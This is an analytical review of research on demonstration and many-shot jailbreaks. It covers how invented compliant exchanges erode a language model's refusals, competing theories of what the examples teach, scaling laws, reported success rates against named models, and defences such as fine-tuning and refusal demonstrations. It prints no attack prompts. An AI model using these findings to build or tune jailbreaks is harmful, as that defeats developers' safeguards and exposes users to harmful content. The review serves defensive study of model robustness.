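# Do jailbreak demonstrations teach general compliance? Mismatched topics, few-shot attacks and strengthened variants

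## What a demonstration jailbreak is and what a topic mismatch can show

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. In a demonstration jailbreak, the prompt opens with a series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and it ends with a real request. Many models will then answer a request that they would refuse if it came alone. Researchers have studied the technique since 2023, but they still disagree about what the examples change in the model. The examples might make the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general, or they might only change how it treats one kind of request. Researchers can investigate this by drawing the examples from one category of harm and the final request from another. How much such a test can show depends on how models come to refuse, how examples in a prompt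 change their behaviour, and what researchers count as a successful attack.

### Refusal training and in-context learning

A model that has only learned to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. Developers therefore add safety training, which for years mostly meant refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it outright. The paper also shows that this training can be brittle. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a dryly worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a version that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious terms. Refusal depended more on the apparent intent of the request than on what the answer would contain.

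For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completion training. The reward for an answer is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, while a cautious, general answer can still get a substantial one. Models trained this way often produce replies that are neither refusals nor harmful, which makes jailbreaks harder to measure.

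Demonstration jailbreaks exploit in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. If a prompt lists a dozen film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and ends with an unlabelled review, the model will usually supply the missing label. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe this formally in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Given pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) and a new input, the model learns the mapping from x to y and applies it to the new input.

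Examples of this kind normally specify a task, but Wei and colleagues used examples from many kinds of task, whose only common feature was that the assistant answered toxic requests. They argued that such examples affect the model's general level of safety, so they need not be relevant to the attacker's request. A topic mismatch between the examples and the request tests that claim.

### The structure of the attack

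Each invented exchange is called a demonstration, or shot, and the request at the end is the target request. The attacker sends the whole dialogue as a single input, so the model never produced the assistant's earlier "answers". *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the plain version of the attack needs access through a programming interface, because consumer services such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented history.

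How a jailbreak result should be interpreted depends partly on the content of the demonstrations. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, distinguish harmful demonstrations, in which the assistant helps with a harmful request, from benign ones, in which it helps with a harmless request. The assistant complies in both, but a safety-trained model should refuse only the harmful request. One of the datasets that Anil and colleagues used fits neither category, because it pairs innocent questions, about guitars or cookery for instance, with abusive replies. A model that learns to insult people from such examples has changed its behaviour, but the result is weak evidence about its readiness to answer harmful requests.

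The attack has a short form and a long form. A few-shot attack uses up to about 20 demonstrations, and Wei and colleagues reported that it succeeded against GPT-4 81% of the time. Many-shot jailbreaking uses dozens to hundreds of demonstrations. It became practical when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. During 2023 the largest windows grew from around 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 10 million, and Anil and colleagues used prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. The cut-off between the two forms is a convention, since their prompts have the same structure.

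### Two measures of success

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of target requests for which the attack worked, as judged by a person or, far more often, a program. Safety-trained models do not refuse every harmful request even without demonstrations, so only a rise above that baseline can be attributed to the demonstrations. Dai and Patel gave four open models 1,404 harmful requests without demonstrations, and the share not refused ranged from 10.3% for GPT-OSS-20B to 33.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

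The success rate also doesn't reveal changes in the probability of a harmful answer when that probability stays very low. Suppose some demonstrations raise it from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A researcher who samples 500 replies before and after adding the demonstrations will very probably see no harmful answers and report a success rate of 0% both times.

Anil and colleagues therefore used a second measure as well, the negative log-likelihood. They took a harmful answer that already existed and calculated how improbable the model found it:

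NLL = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

Here q₁, a₁ and so on are the requests and answers in the n demonstrations, q\* is the target request, a\* is the harmful answer to it, and E is the average over many such prompts. A lower value means that the model assigns the harmful answer a higher probability. In the example above, the measure would fall clearly, from 13.8 to 9.2 (using natural logarithms), even though the success rate has not changed.

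Anil and colleagues found that this quantity follows a power law as demonstrations accumulate:

NLL ≈ C·n^(−α) + K

When K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the relation plots as a straight line. C sets the line's intercept, and α sets how steeply it falls as shots are added. The two can change independently, so a change to the model or the prompt may make the first harmful answer less likely without slowing the effect of further examples.

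This measure also has a weakness, because it tracks the probability of one particular text, which depends on the text's length, tone and layout as well as its subject. In the standard set-up, the answers in the demonstrations and the answer under test come from the same source and are similar, so some of the fall in negative log-likelihood may reflect the model imitating their style. A fall is good evidence that the examples affect the model, but weaker evidence that they make it more willing to help. Researchers also need access to the model's token probabilities, and Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models because they could not get them.

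### When a reply is neither a refusal nor harmful

Programs that score attacks are either refusal classifiers, which check whether the model declined, or harmfulness judges, which check whether the reply contains harmful material. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) has separate labels for refusal, harmfulness of the reply and harmfulness of the request. It separates the first two because a harmfulness judge cannot tell a correct answer from a mistaken refusal when both are harmless, as when a user asks how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program).

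Replies that neither refuse nor help are the more troublesome case with demonstration jailbreaks. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) scored the same attacks both by searching replies for a list of refusal phrases and by using a model trained to spot harmful content. Against Qwen-2.5-7B, with 64 ordinary demonstrations and requests from the AdvBench collection, the phrase search gave a success rate of 42.31% and the harmfulness judge gave 10.58%. When they read the replies, they found that the model often produced harmless text loosely related to the request. For GLM-4-9B in the same conditions, the judge gave the higher rate, 36.15% compared with 27.89% for the phrase search, presumably because a harmful reply can still contain an apologetic phrase from the list. These rates are all somewhat high because a request counted as answered if any of three attempts succeeded.

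Phrase matching is the crudest method in use. The word-based screen in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) counts even an empty reply as a non-refusal, and the paper states that passing the screen does not establish harmful compliance. Anil and colleagues did better by prompting Claude 2.0 to separate refusals from potentially harmful replies, and this classifier agreed with about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled cases. But even an accurate refusal detector cannot show that a reply that isn't a refusal is a successful jailbreak. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six automated evaluators on human-labelled data that included 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them a refusal. A perfect refusal classifier would have counted all 330 as successes, but human labellers marked only 73 as successful jailbreaks.

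None of the eight attacks that produced those 330 replies was a demonstration jailbreak, so the proportion does not apply directly to demonstration jailbreaks, but it indicates how wide the gap can be. Switching to a harmfulness judge does not fully close that gap. Among the same replies, the JailbreakBench evaluator passed some as successful, and roughly a third of those were failures by the human labels. The best performer was JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each one. It wrongly passed 3.9% of the failures.

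The right way to score what demonstrations teach depends on the question. Counting non-refusals, as Dai and Patel do, is a reasonable way to test whether examples weaken refusal. But it overstates how often examples lead a model to give harmful help, probably by more in models that have learned to give safe partial replies.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Refusal seems to involve two steps. The model first recognizes that a request is harmful, which is called harm recognition, and then declines. A model could do the first without the second. For example, Anil and colleagues produced their test material with a "helpful-only" model, which has been trained to follow instructions but has had no harmlessness training. They had it write lists of questions that a language model ought not to answer harmfully, and then harmful answers to those questions. It distinguished harmful questions from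 harmless ones well enough for the researchers to build a dataset from its output, but it had no trained tendency to act on the difference.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, use a probe to distinguish a safety-trained model's judgement of harm from its refusal. They describe what a user wants and ask the model whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. A model that correctly judges a request to make a bomb as harmful should answer "Certainly", which cannot be confused with a refusal. Their measurements inside the models also point to separate signals for harmfulness and refusal.

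After reading the examples in a demonstration jailbreak, a model might no longer recognize the target request as harmful, or it might recognize the harm as before and answer anyway. The reply alone does not show which happened.

### The logic of the mismatch test

In the standard attack, the demonstrations and the target request come from the same category. If examples of assistants helping with deception lead a model to help with deception, the result fits almost any explanation, including the narrow one that the model now treats deception as acceptable and has not otherwise changed.

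A topic mismatch removes that ambiguity. Anil and colleagues took target requests from the category of deception and compared matched demonstrations with two mismatched sets, one drawn only from discrimination and the other from every category except deception. Suppose that the examples about discrimination unlock a request about deception. Nothing in the prompt has presented deception as acceptable, so the model has not merely been persuaded on that point. Whatever changed must reach beyond the category in the examples. (Anil and colleagues saw both transfer and failure, depending on how varied the examples were.)

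The inference depends on the categories being truly separate, which is not guaranteed. Anil and colleagues based theirs on the usage policies of large AI companies, and their "deceptive or misleading content" category included fake reviews, secret tracking of individuals and pyramid schemes. Examples in the illegal goods and services category could easily resemble some of these. Transfer from a mixture of all the other categories is therefore weaker evidence than transfer from a single distant one, because a mixture is more likely to contain a category similar to the target.

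When demonstrations fail to transfer to another category, they may have changed only how the model treats their own category. Or they may have had a general effect that was too small to unlock the target, which the model may treat as more serious than anything in the examples. To tell which, researchers need to know whether the same demonstrations unlock requests from their own category, and how much they change the negative log-likelihood of answers in the target category.

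Even clean transfer leaves a question open, which a simple model of refusal makes precise. Let h(q) be the harm the language model assigns to a request q, and suppose it refuses whenever h(q) exceeds a threshold t. If the demonstrations only made it reassess discrimination, h would fall for requests about discrimination and stay the same for all others. It would then still refuse requests about deception, so transfer rules this explanation out.

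Now suppose instead that the examples make the model judge every request less harmful, lowering h by an amount d. It will refuse when h(q) − d > t. If the examples leave h unchanged but raise the threshold by d, the model will be more willing to answer requests it still recognizes as harmful, and will refuse when h(q) > t + d. The two conditions are equivalent, so both models would refuse exactly the same requests, and no combination of demonstration topics and target topics could distinguish them. Telling them apart requires measuring h separately, either by asking the model about the harm in a request, as Zhao and colleagues do, or by looking for the harm signal in its internal activity.

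## Four accounts of what the examples change

Using examples on a different topic from the request can rule out one explanation of why a demonstration jailbreak works, but not several others. The examples might teach the model to comply with any request. They might teach it to answer harmful requests in particular, on any subject. They might lead it to treat just one kind of request as acceptable. Or their content might hardly matter, because any long enough prompt weakens refusal. These accounts overlap, since a model that complies with any request will also answer harmful ones, and more than one could be true of the same model. But they imply different results for examples that are off-topic, harmless or meaningless.

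### Compliance with any request

In every demonstration, harmful or benign, a user asks for something and the assistant provides it. The simplest account is that the model picks up this regularity and extends it to the target request. Dai and Patel call this the total-count hypothesis. If a prompt contains N_b benign and N_h harmful demonstrations, the probability that the model complies with a harmful target depends only on their sum:

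P(comply | N_b, N_h) = f(N_b + N_h)

On this hypothesis, 32 benign demonstrations have the same effect as 32 harmful ones. Replacing some of one kind with the other should not change the compliance rate.

*PANDAS* offers an argument for why such a pattern might overcome safety training. It builds on an earlier idea that jailbreaks force a model to choose between two things its training penalized, producing harmful content and failing to follow instructions. Some jailbreaks do this openly, by forbidding the model to refuse. Ma, Pan and Farahmand argue that a long run of compliant exchanges does it implicitly, because each exchange strengthens the instruction-following pattern until breaking it carries a larger penalty than giving a harmful answer. As evidence, they cite Anil and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks succeed more often as demonstrations accumulate.

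That finding isn't conclusive, because the demonstrations were harmful, and success would rise in the same way if the model were learning to answer harmful requests specifically. Still, the account has the advantage of not requiring the model to recognize that the examples are harmful.

The main objection is that safety-trained models already answer harmless requests, so a benign demonstration shows them nothing new. A defender could argue for a weaker version, which Dai and Patel call amplification, in which benign examples make the model somewhat more cooperative but harmful ones have a larger effect. This is one form of their joint-count hypothesis, under which compliance depends separately on the numbers of benign and harmful examples, as f(N_b, N_h). The other form is dilution, in which benign examples reinforce the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant and so make it less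 likely to answer a harmful request.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a theory that makes the next two accounts easier to state. The parts of a document usually belong together, so a model trained to predict the next word does better if it infers what kind of document the text comes from. Short biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". According to the theory, it has inferred the hidden "concept" that the examples share.

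The inference follows Bayes' rule. Each concept θ starts with a prior probability P(θ), which the model acquired in training. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies the theory to jailbreaks and writes the probability after k examples as:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) · P(y₁ | x₁, θ) · … · P(yₖ | xₖ, θ)

A concept becomes more probable whenever it gives an example's answer a higher probability than the other concepts do. The model then predicts the next answer by averaging over the concepts, weighted by their probability.

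Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, these predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that the concept behind the examples is distinguishable from all others. This requires each example to carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion caused by joining unrelated examples.

Demonstration jailbreaks can easily fail this condition. Suppose an assistant answers a series of requests for discriminatory material. Its answers fit the concepts "answers discriminatory requests" and "answers harmful requests of every kind" equally well, and more answers of the same sort will not help the model distinguish them.

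### Compliance with harmful requests of every kind

Wei and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by allowing only two possibilities. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a harmful distribution P_H and a safe distribution P_S:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Safety training makes it small, but they argue that it cannot realistically reach zero, partly because the training data contain toxic text. They draw on *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), which proves within its formal framework that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability.

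In Wei and colleagues' model, harmful examples leave both distributions as they are and shift weight from the safe one to the harmful one. Three assumptions make it possible to calculate how many examples this takes:

- **Independence on requests.** Both distributions give every request the same probability, so only the answers count as evidence.
- **Robustness to context.** Within either distribution, the answer to a request does not depend on the earlier conversation.
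- **Distinguishability.** For every harmful request, the harmful distribution's preferred answer is more than e^Δ times as probable under that distribution as under the safe one, where Δ is a positive constant. The reverse holds for the safe distribution's preferred answer.

With the first two assumptions, the evidence in a whole prompt reduces to a product of separate ratios, one for each answer. The third limits the size of that product:

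P_S(prompt) / P_H(prompt) = ∏ P_S(aᵢ | qᵢ) / P_H(aᵢ | qᵢ) ≤ e^(−kΔ)

Wei and colleagues define risk as the expected harmfulness of the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that the model's risk differs from that of the purely harmful distribution by at most 2/λ times this ratio. To bring the difference down to a chosen value ε, it is therefore enough that:

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

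For example, if Δ = 1, λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the three logarithms are 0.69, 6.91 and 2.30. They add up to 9.90, so 10 harmful examples are enough. If safety training made λ ten times smaller, only 13 would be needed. Because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/λ, even a large reduction in the harmful distribution's weight gives limited protection.

For the opposite shift, towards the safe distribution, the term ln 1/λ becomes ln 1/(1 − λ), which is almost zero here. The total is then about 3.0, so three safe examples are enough. Wei and colleagues link this asymmetry to their experiments, which used only one or two refusals as a defence but up to 20 harmful examples in an attack. But the comparison makes safe examples look more powerful than they are. With λ = 0.001, the model's risk is already within 0.001 of the safe distribution's, so it needs no examples to come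 within 0.1. The bound gives a number of examples that is sufficient, but fewer may be enough.

The bound contains Δ, λ and ε, but no term for the topic of the examples or how close it is to the target's topic. This is because the bound assumes robustness to context, meaning that the harmful distribution answers a request in the same way whatever came before. Under this assumption, the only effect examples about discrimination can have is to increase the weight on the harmful distribution, which answers questions about both discrimination and deception. They cannot make that distribution more likely to answer the questions about discrimination.

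The other two assumptions rule out the remaining ways topic could matter. Under distinguishability, every harmful example has at least weight Δ, whatever its category. Under independence on requests, the model learns nothing from the questions all sharing one subject. Wei and colleagues therefore assume that topic is irrelevant, so their derivation is not evidence that it is. Experiments with mismatched topics test whether the assumptions hold.

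The theorem covers only examples with harmful requests. But if both distributions answer a harmless request the same way, a benign demonstration has a ratio of 1 and does not shift weight between them. This matches Dai and Patel's harmful-count hypothesis, P(comply | N_b, N_h) = f(N_h). Adding benign demonstrations should then have no effect, while replacing them with harmful ones should increase compliance.

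### Whether models have a single harmful mode

Some research suggests that safety training lowers the starting probability of harmful behaviour without removing the ability to learn it from examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how quickly a Bayesian learner would come to expect more examples of the same kind. They tested it on small models trained on synthetic data, fitting it to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicting the rest. Its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law that Anil and colleagues used. When they fitted whole curves, the two performed about equally well. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that alignment had reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour (λ in Wei and colleagues' terms) but not how readily the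 model learned it in context.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a related model on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave Llama examples of yes-or-no answers in the voice of a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured how often it continued in character. As the number of examples grew, this probability followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then suddenly, then levelling off. On data not used for fitting, their model's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98.

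These results are good evidence that examples act cumulatively, but they don't show how broad the learned concept is. Arora and colleagues' formula treats all the examples in a prompt as identical, and Bigelow and colleagues compared one chosen persona with everything else. Neither analysis tests whether examples of one harmful behaviour would make a different one more likely.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, extended the two-part mixture to models that take images as well as text. They express the balance between the harmful and safe modes as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

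L = ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + Σαᵢ − Σβⱼ − Σγᵢⱼ

Each harmful example adds evidence αᵢ for the harmful mode, and each benign example subtracts βⱼ, where refusals count as benign. With only harmful examples, each worth 1, and λ again at 0.001, the probability of the harmful mode is 2% after three examples, 13% after five, 52% after seven and 96% after ten. These probabilities follow the same S-shape that Bigelow and colleagues observed.

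The last term reintroduces topic into the theory. It subtracts γᵢⱼ for the overlap between each pair of harmful examples, which is larger when their categories are similar. Eight examples on one subject therefore provide less evidence than eight on different subjects. In the text-attack experiments, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 26% when the examples came from one category to 42% when they came from eight. However, a wider mixture is also more likely to include the target request's own category, so the rise may not reflect transfer between categories.

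Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They recorded its internal states under various prompts and fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. The two-cluster model did best on a score that penalizes unnecessary complexity. But refusals and compliant answers differ in many ways, and that difference alone might produce two clusters, even if the model has no single harmful mode covering every category.

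In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues give stronger evidence for a shared mechanism. They identified parameters that helped models produce harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing roughly 0.0005–0.001% of all parameters greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. When they chose the parameters using only requests for malware, the model also produced less hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. They had excluded requests that fell into both the category used to choose the parameters and the one used for testing, so overlapping examples are unlikely to explain the result.

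Different kinds of harmful answer therefore seem to depend partly on the same parameters. But Orgad and colleagues' main tests used jailbreaks other than demonstrations, such as starting the model's answer for it or disabling its ability to refuse. They do not establish that demonstrations act on these parameters, or that examples from one category activate them for all the others.

There are also reasons to doubt that in-context learning is strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes research that found language models violate the martingale property, a consistency condition that a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Wei and colleagues' formula gives the same result whatever the order of the demonstrations, but Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations had more effect when they came just before the target request.

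*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that adding one fixed safety example at the end of the prompt substantially reduced the success of many-shot attacks. This is also hard to explain if every example carries equal weight, because one safe example would then cancel only one harmful one. The paper instead compares the effect of demonstrations to fine-tuning, in that the model's internal representation of the target request drifts away from the region associated with refusal as demonstrations accumulate. That could explain why a single late example has such a large effect, but it leaves open whether the drift is the same for every category of request.

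### Permission for one kind of request

The narrowest account is that examples about discrimination teach the model to answer requests about discrimination and nothing else. It matters mainly because mismatch tests are meant to rule it out, and no one in the literature clearly defends it. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes close when it describes the standard attack as teaching a model to treat harmful responses as appropriate behaviour, but it does not limit this to the category in the examples.

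The account is still reasonable because ordinary in-context learning is often narrow. Examples of labelled film reviews teach a model to label film reviews, not everything else it reads. Bayesian inference can produce the same narrowness if the questions count as evidence along with the answers. Wei and colleagues' independence assumption prevents the questions from counting, but Xie and colleagues give some reason to drop that assumption. In their analysis, both the information in the inputs and the mapping from inputs to outputs contribute to in-context learning.

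Suppose the model is choosing between a narrow concept and a broad one. Under the narrow concept, users ask almost entirely for discriminatory material and the assistant provides it. Under the broad concept, users ask for harmful material from ten equally common categories, including discrimination, and the assistant provides all of it. Each request about discrimination is roughly ten times as probable under the narrow concept, so five such examples favor it by a factor of about 100,000. A target request about deception is evidence for the broad concept, but the model sees only one such request, at the end.

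Varied examples would have the opposite effect, because requests from other categories are very unlikely under the narrow concept. This could explain why Anil and colleagues found that a mixture of categories transferred to a new one when a single category did not. If so, a failure to transfer might only show that examples on a single topic are better evidence for something narrower, not that demonstrations can't teach general compliance.

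### Length alone

Kim and colleagues argue that a prompt's length matters more than its content. Adding demonstrations normally makes a prompt longer, so they separated the two effects by filling a 128,000-token context with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens in the prompt, while the number of examples mainly affected the point at which the rate began to dip. They also found that the topic made little consistent difference, and that harmless or even meaningless material could work as well as harmful examples.

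If longer prompts alone weaken refusal, demonstrations need not teach the model anything about harm. Models often perform worse on long inputs and tend to make poorer use of material in the middle. Refusal might be another ability that deteriorates. The theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* also links longer prompts to unwanted behaviour, but it lends this account little support. It concerns the existence of prompts that trigger a given behaviour, and does not imply that adding irrelevant text would work.

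Kim and colleagues' own results are hard to reconcile with a simple effect of length. With malicious instructions, the success rate peaked at 512–1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum. If length steadily weakened refusal, the rate should have kept rising. Their later experiments also used an instruction that gave the model a malicious role. With a harmless instruction, attacks mostly failed until the context became very long. Length may therefore act partly by changing how a model responds to the malicious instruction.

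Kim and colleagues also interpret the success of harmless examples as a sign that models develop a general tendency to respond regardless of content. This interpretation is closer to the total-count hypothesis than to an effect of length. Plain meaningless prose can help separate the two because it adds length without showing an assistant complying.

### What each account predicts

Only the narrow permission account predicts that mismatched harmful examples will fail, so telling the other three apart requires benign demonstrations and meaningless text. The prompts being compared also need to be the same length, or an effect of length could be mistaken for an effect of content. The predictions below are for the strict form of each account. Amplification, dilution and overlap between examples would all make the predicted differences less clear.

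| What the examples change | Harmful examples from another category | Benign demonstrations | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model complies with any request | Work as well as matched examples | Work as well as harmful ones | No effect as plain prose; possibly some effect as questions and answers |
| The model answers harmful requests of every kind | Work as well as matched examples | No effect | No effect |
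| The model accepts one kind of harmful request | No effect on the target | No effect | No effect |
| A longer prompt weakens refusal | Work as well as matched examples | Work as well as harmful ones | Works as well as harmful examples |

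## How many examples are needed

All four accounts predict that adding harmful examples on the target's own subject will make a harmful answer more likely, but none specifies how many examples this takes. The measured numbers range from one to several hundred. Much of that range comes from differences between models, requests and scoring methods. But the way the likelihood of a harmful answer increases with the number of examples, and the way safety training alters that increase, give some evidence about what the examples change.

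### From a handful of examples to hundreds

Wei and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2023, with up to 20 examples. On AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 was 0% with one example, 1% with five, 46% with ten, 79% with 15 and 81% with 20. The rate against Vicuna, a small open model, was 45% with five examples and 87% with ten.

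These figures come from models several generations old, and they are weak evidence about general compliance. The examples and the target requests both came from AdvBench, so some examples may have closely resembled the target. Wei and colleagues also tried target requests from a second collection, HarmBench, where 20 examples raised GPT-4's rate from 11% to 65%. This is a slightly harder test of transfer, but the two collections cover many of the same kinds of harm, and neither experiment controlled for topic.

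Claude 2.0 needed far more examples. Anil and colleagues measured its rate of harmful answers in four categories, with examples and targets from the same category:

| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
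| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Attacks with 16 examples got harmful answers from Claude 2.0 at most 6% of the time, while attacks with 15 examples succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4. The gap may partly reflect a real difference in robustness, but the two studies also used different requests, examples and judges. A separate part of Anil's team attacked Claude 2.0 with HarmBench requests and succeeded 31% of the time with 128 examples. The best attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded 2% of the time.

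The number of examples needed to "break" a model depends on the behaviour as well as the model. Claude 2.0 began insulting users in more than half of its replies after about eight abusive examples. On yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic attitudes, all five models that Anil and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, gave the undesirable answer almost every time after more than 128 examples.

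### What the power law predicts

Eight examples barely changed the attack success rate on Claude 2.0. But the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers was already falling along the curve C·n^(−α) + K, where n is the number of examples and K is the value the curve approaches as n grows.

The formula makes it possible to calculate what a defence is worth. Suppose that K is zero and that extra safety training raises C by 20% without changing α. To get back to the old negative log-likelihood, an attacker who used n examples now needs n′, where:

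1.2C·n′^(−α) = C·n^(−α), so n′ = 1.2^(1/α)·n

If α is 0.5, n′ is 1.44 times n, so an attack that took 100 examples now takes 144. If α is 0.1, the same training multiplies the number of examples by 6.2. Raising the intercept therefore gives more protection when the curve is shallow, but an attacker with enough room in the context window can always overcome this by adding examples. Bringing α to zero or raising K above the level at which the model starts to comply would prevent that.

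The formula is less reliable at the start of the curve, because it goes to infinity when there are no examples. Anil and colleagues also tried a version that stays finite there, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which fit the psychopathy results well even for small n. Its extra adjustable parameter, n_c, makes a good fit easier to get.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve, a power law, on six ordinary question-answering datasets unrelated to harm. They proposed a simplified model to explain it, in which one component of the network averages a signal from every example in the prompt. As the number of examples, n, grows, the average approaches its long-run value, and the expected gap between the attack's success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They did not test whether real models work this way. But if many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful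 examples, it should produce a power law whatever the examples teach, so the curve alone cannot show whether they teach general compliance or something narrower.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper curves, so they learned more from each added example. Zhang and colleagues found something similar among the Qwen3-VL models, although they measured success rates and combined the examples with adversarial changes to the input. With 12 examples, the text attack's success rate rose by 39 percentage points against the largest model (from 21% to 60%) and by 35 points against the smallest (from 37% to 72%).

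### What safety training does to the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while a model went through ordinary safety training, first supervised learning on good answers and then reinforcement learning. Both stages raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely at any given number of examples, but neither reduced the slope.

They then trained models on the attack itself. For supervised learning, they built a dataset of prompts with up to ten examples, each ending in a harmless answer, and tested the trained model on prompts with up to 30 examples. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts and penalized harmful answers. Again the intercept rose and the slope stayed about the same. They also saw no significant change in K. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B.

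In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result from the earlier study, which Panickssery had also worked on. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks with 8 to 65 examples, each ending in a refusal or a polite answer. In half of these attacks, the invented dialogue used made-up speaker labels instead of the model's own markers for user and assistant. The training flattened the slope on all four test sets, two of which came from sources not used in training. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically level.

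Training also improved the replies. With 48 harmful examples from one dataset, judges rated about 55% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 98% after training. With 48 insulting examples, the share rose from about 3% to more than 97%. Anil and colleagues had worried that protection against the attack might damage in-context learning in general, but after fine-tuning, this small model could still learn an unrelated number task from examples as well as before. It also refused fewer harmless requests.

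Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the made-up labels, without which the training did not generalize beyond its own data. The two studies also differ in whether they tested attacks longer than those used in training, which may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery tested on no more than 48 examples, which was within their training range, because Llama's context window, as they used it, held only 8,192 tokens. On one dataset the slope remained slightly negative, and they projected that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples.

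Other training methods have reduced the success rate without removing the problem. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* compares two, MTSA and MUSE, which train models to stay safe over several turns of conversation. On HarmBench requests, MTSA cut the success rate of a many-shot attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 28%, and MUSE cut it to 25%. (The paper gives the length of this attack as 32 examples in one place and 64 in another.) MUSE also made the model refuse 28% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in a standard test, up from 9%. The paper does not report slopes for either method, so it is unclear whether they would hold up better than the training Anil and colleagues tried.

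### Refusals against harmful examples

To test whether examples of refusal strengthen refusal, Wei and colleagues placed them at the start of a prompt, before the attacker's harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, one refusal cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 87% to 59%, and a second brought it to 56%. Anil and colleagues placed 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples, which cut the success rate on Claude 2.0 only from 61% to 54%. Their main text describes this as a result for deception, but their appendix describes test questions from all categories. The appendix is probably right, since 61% is closer to the average undefended rate at 205 examples across the four categories (59%) than to the rate for deception alone (73%).

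The defence looks much weaker in the second experiment, but the harmful examples there outnumbered the refusals by about ten to one, compared with five to one in the first. By a rough calculation, each refusal cancelled about two harmful examples in both experiments. Interpolating between Vicuna's rates at five and ten harmful examples, about six would reach 56% without any refusals, so the two refusals offset about four of the ten. For Claude 2.0, the average undefended rate was 46% at 128 examples and 59% at 205. The 20 refusals lowered the rate by seven points, about as much as removing 45 harmful examples would.

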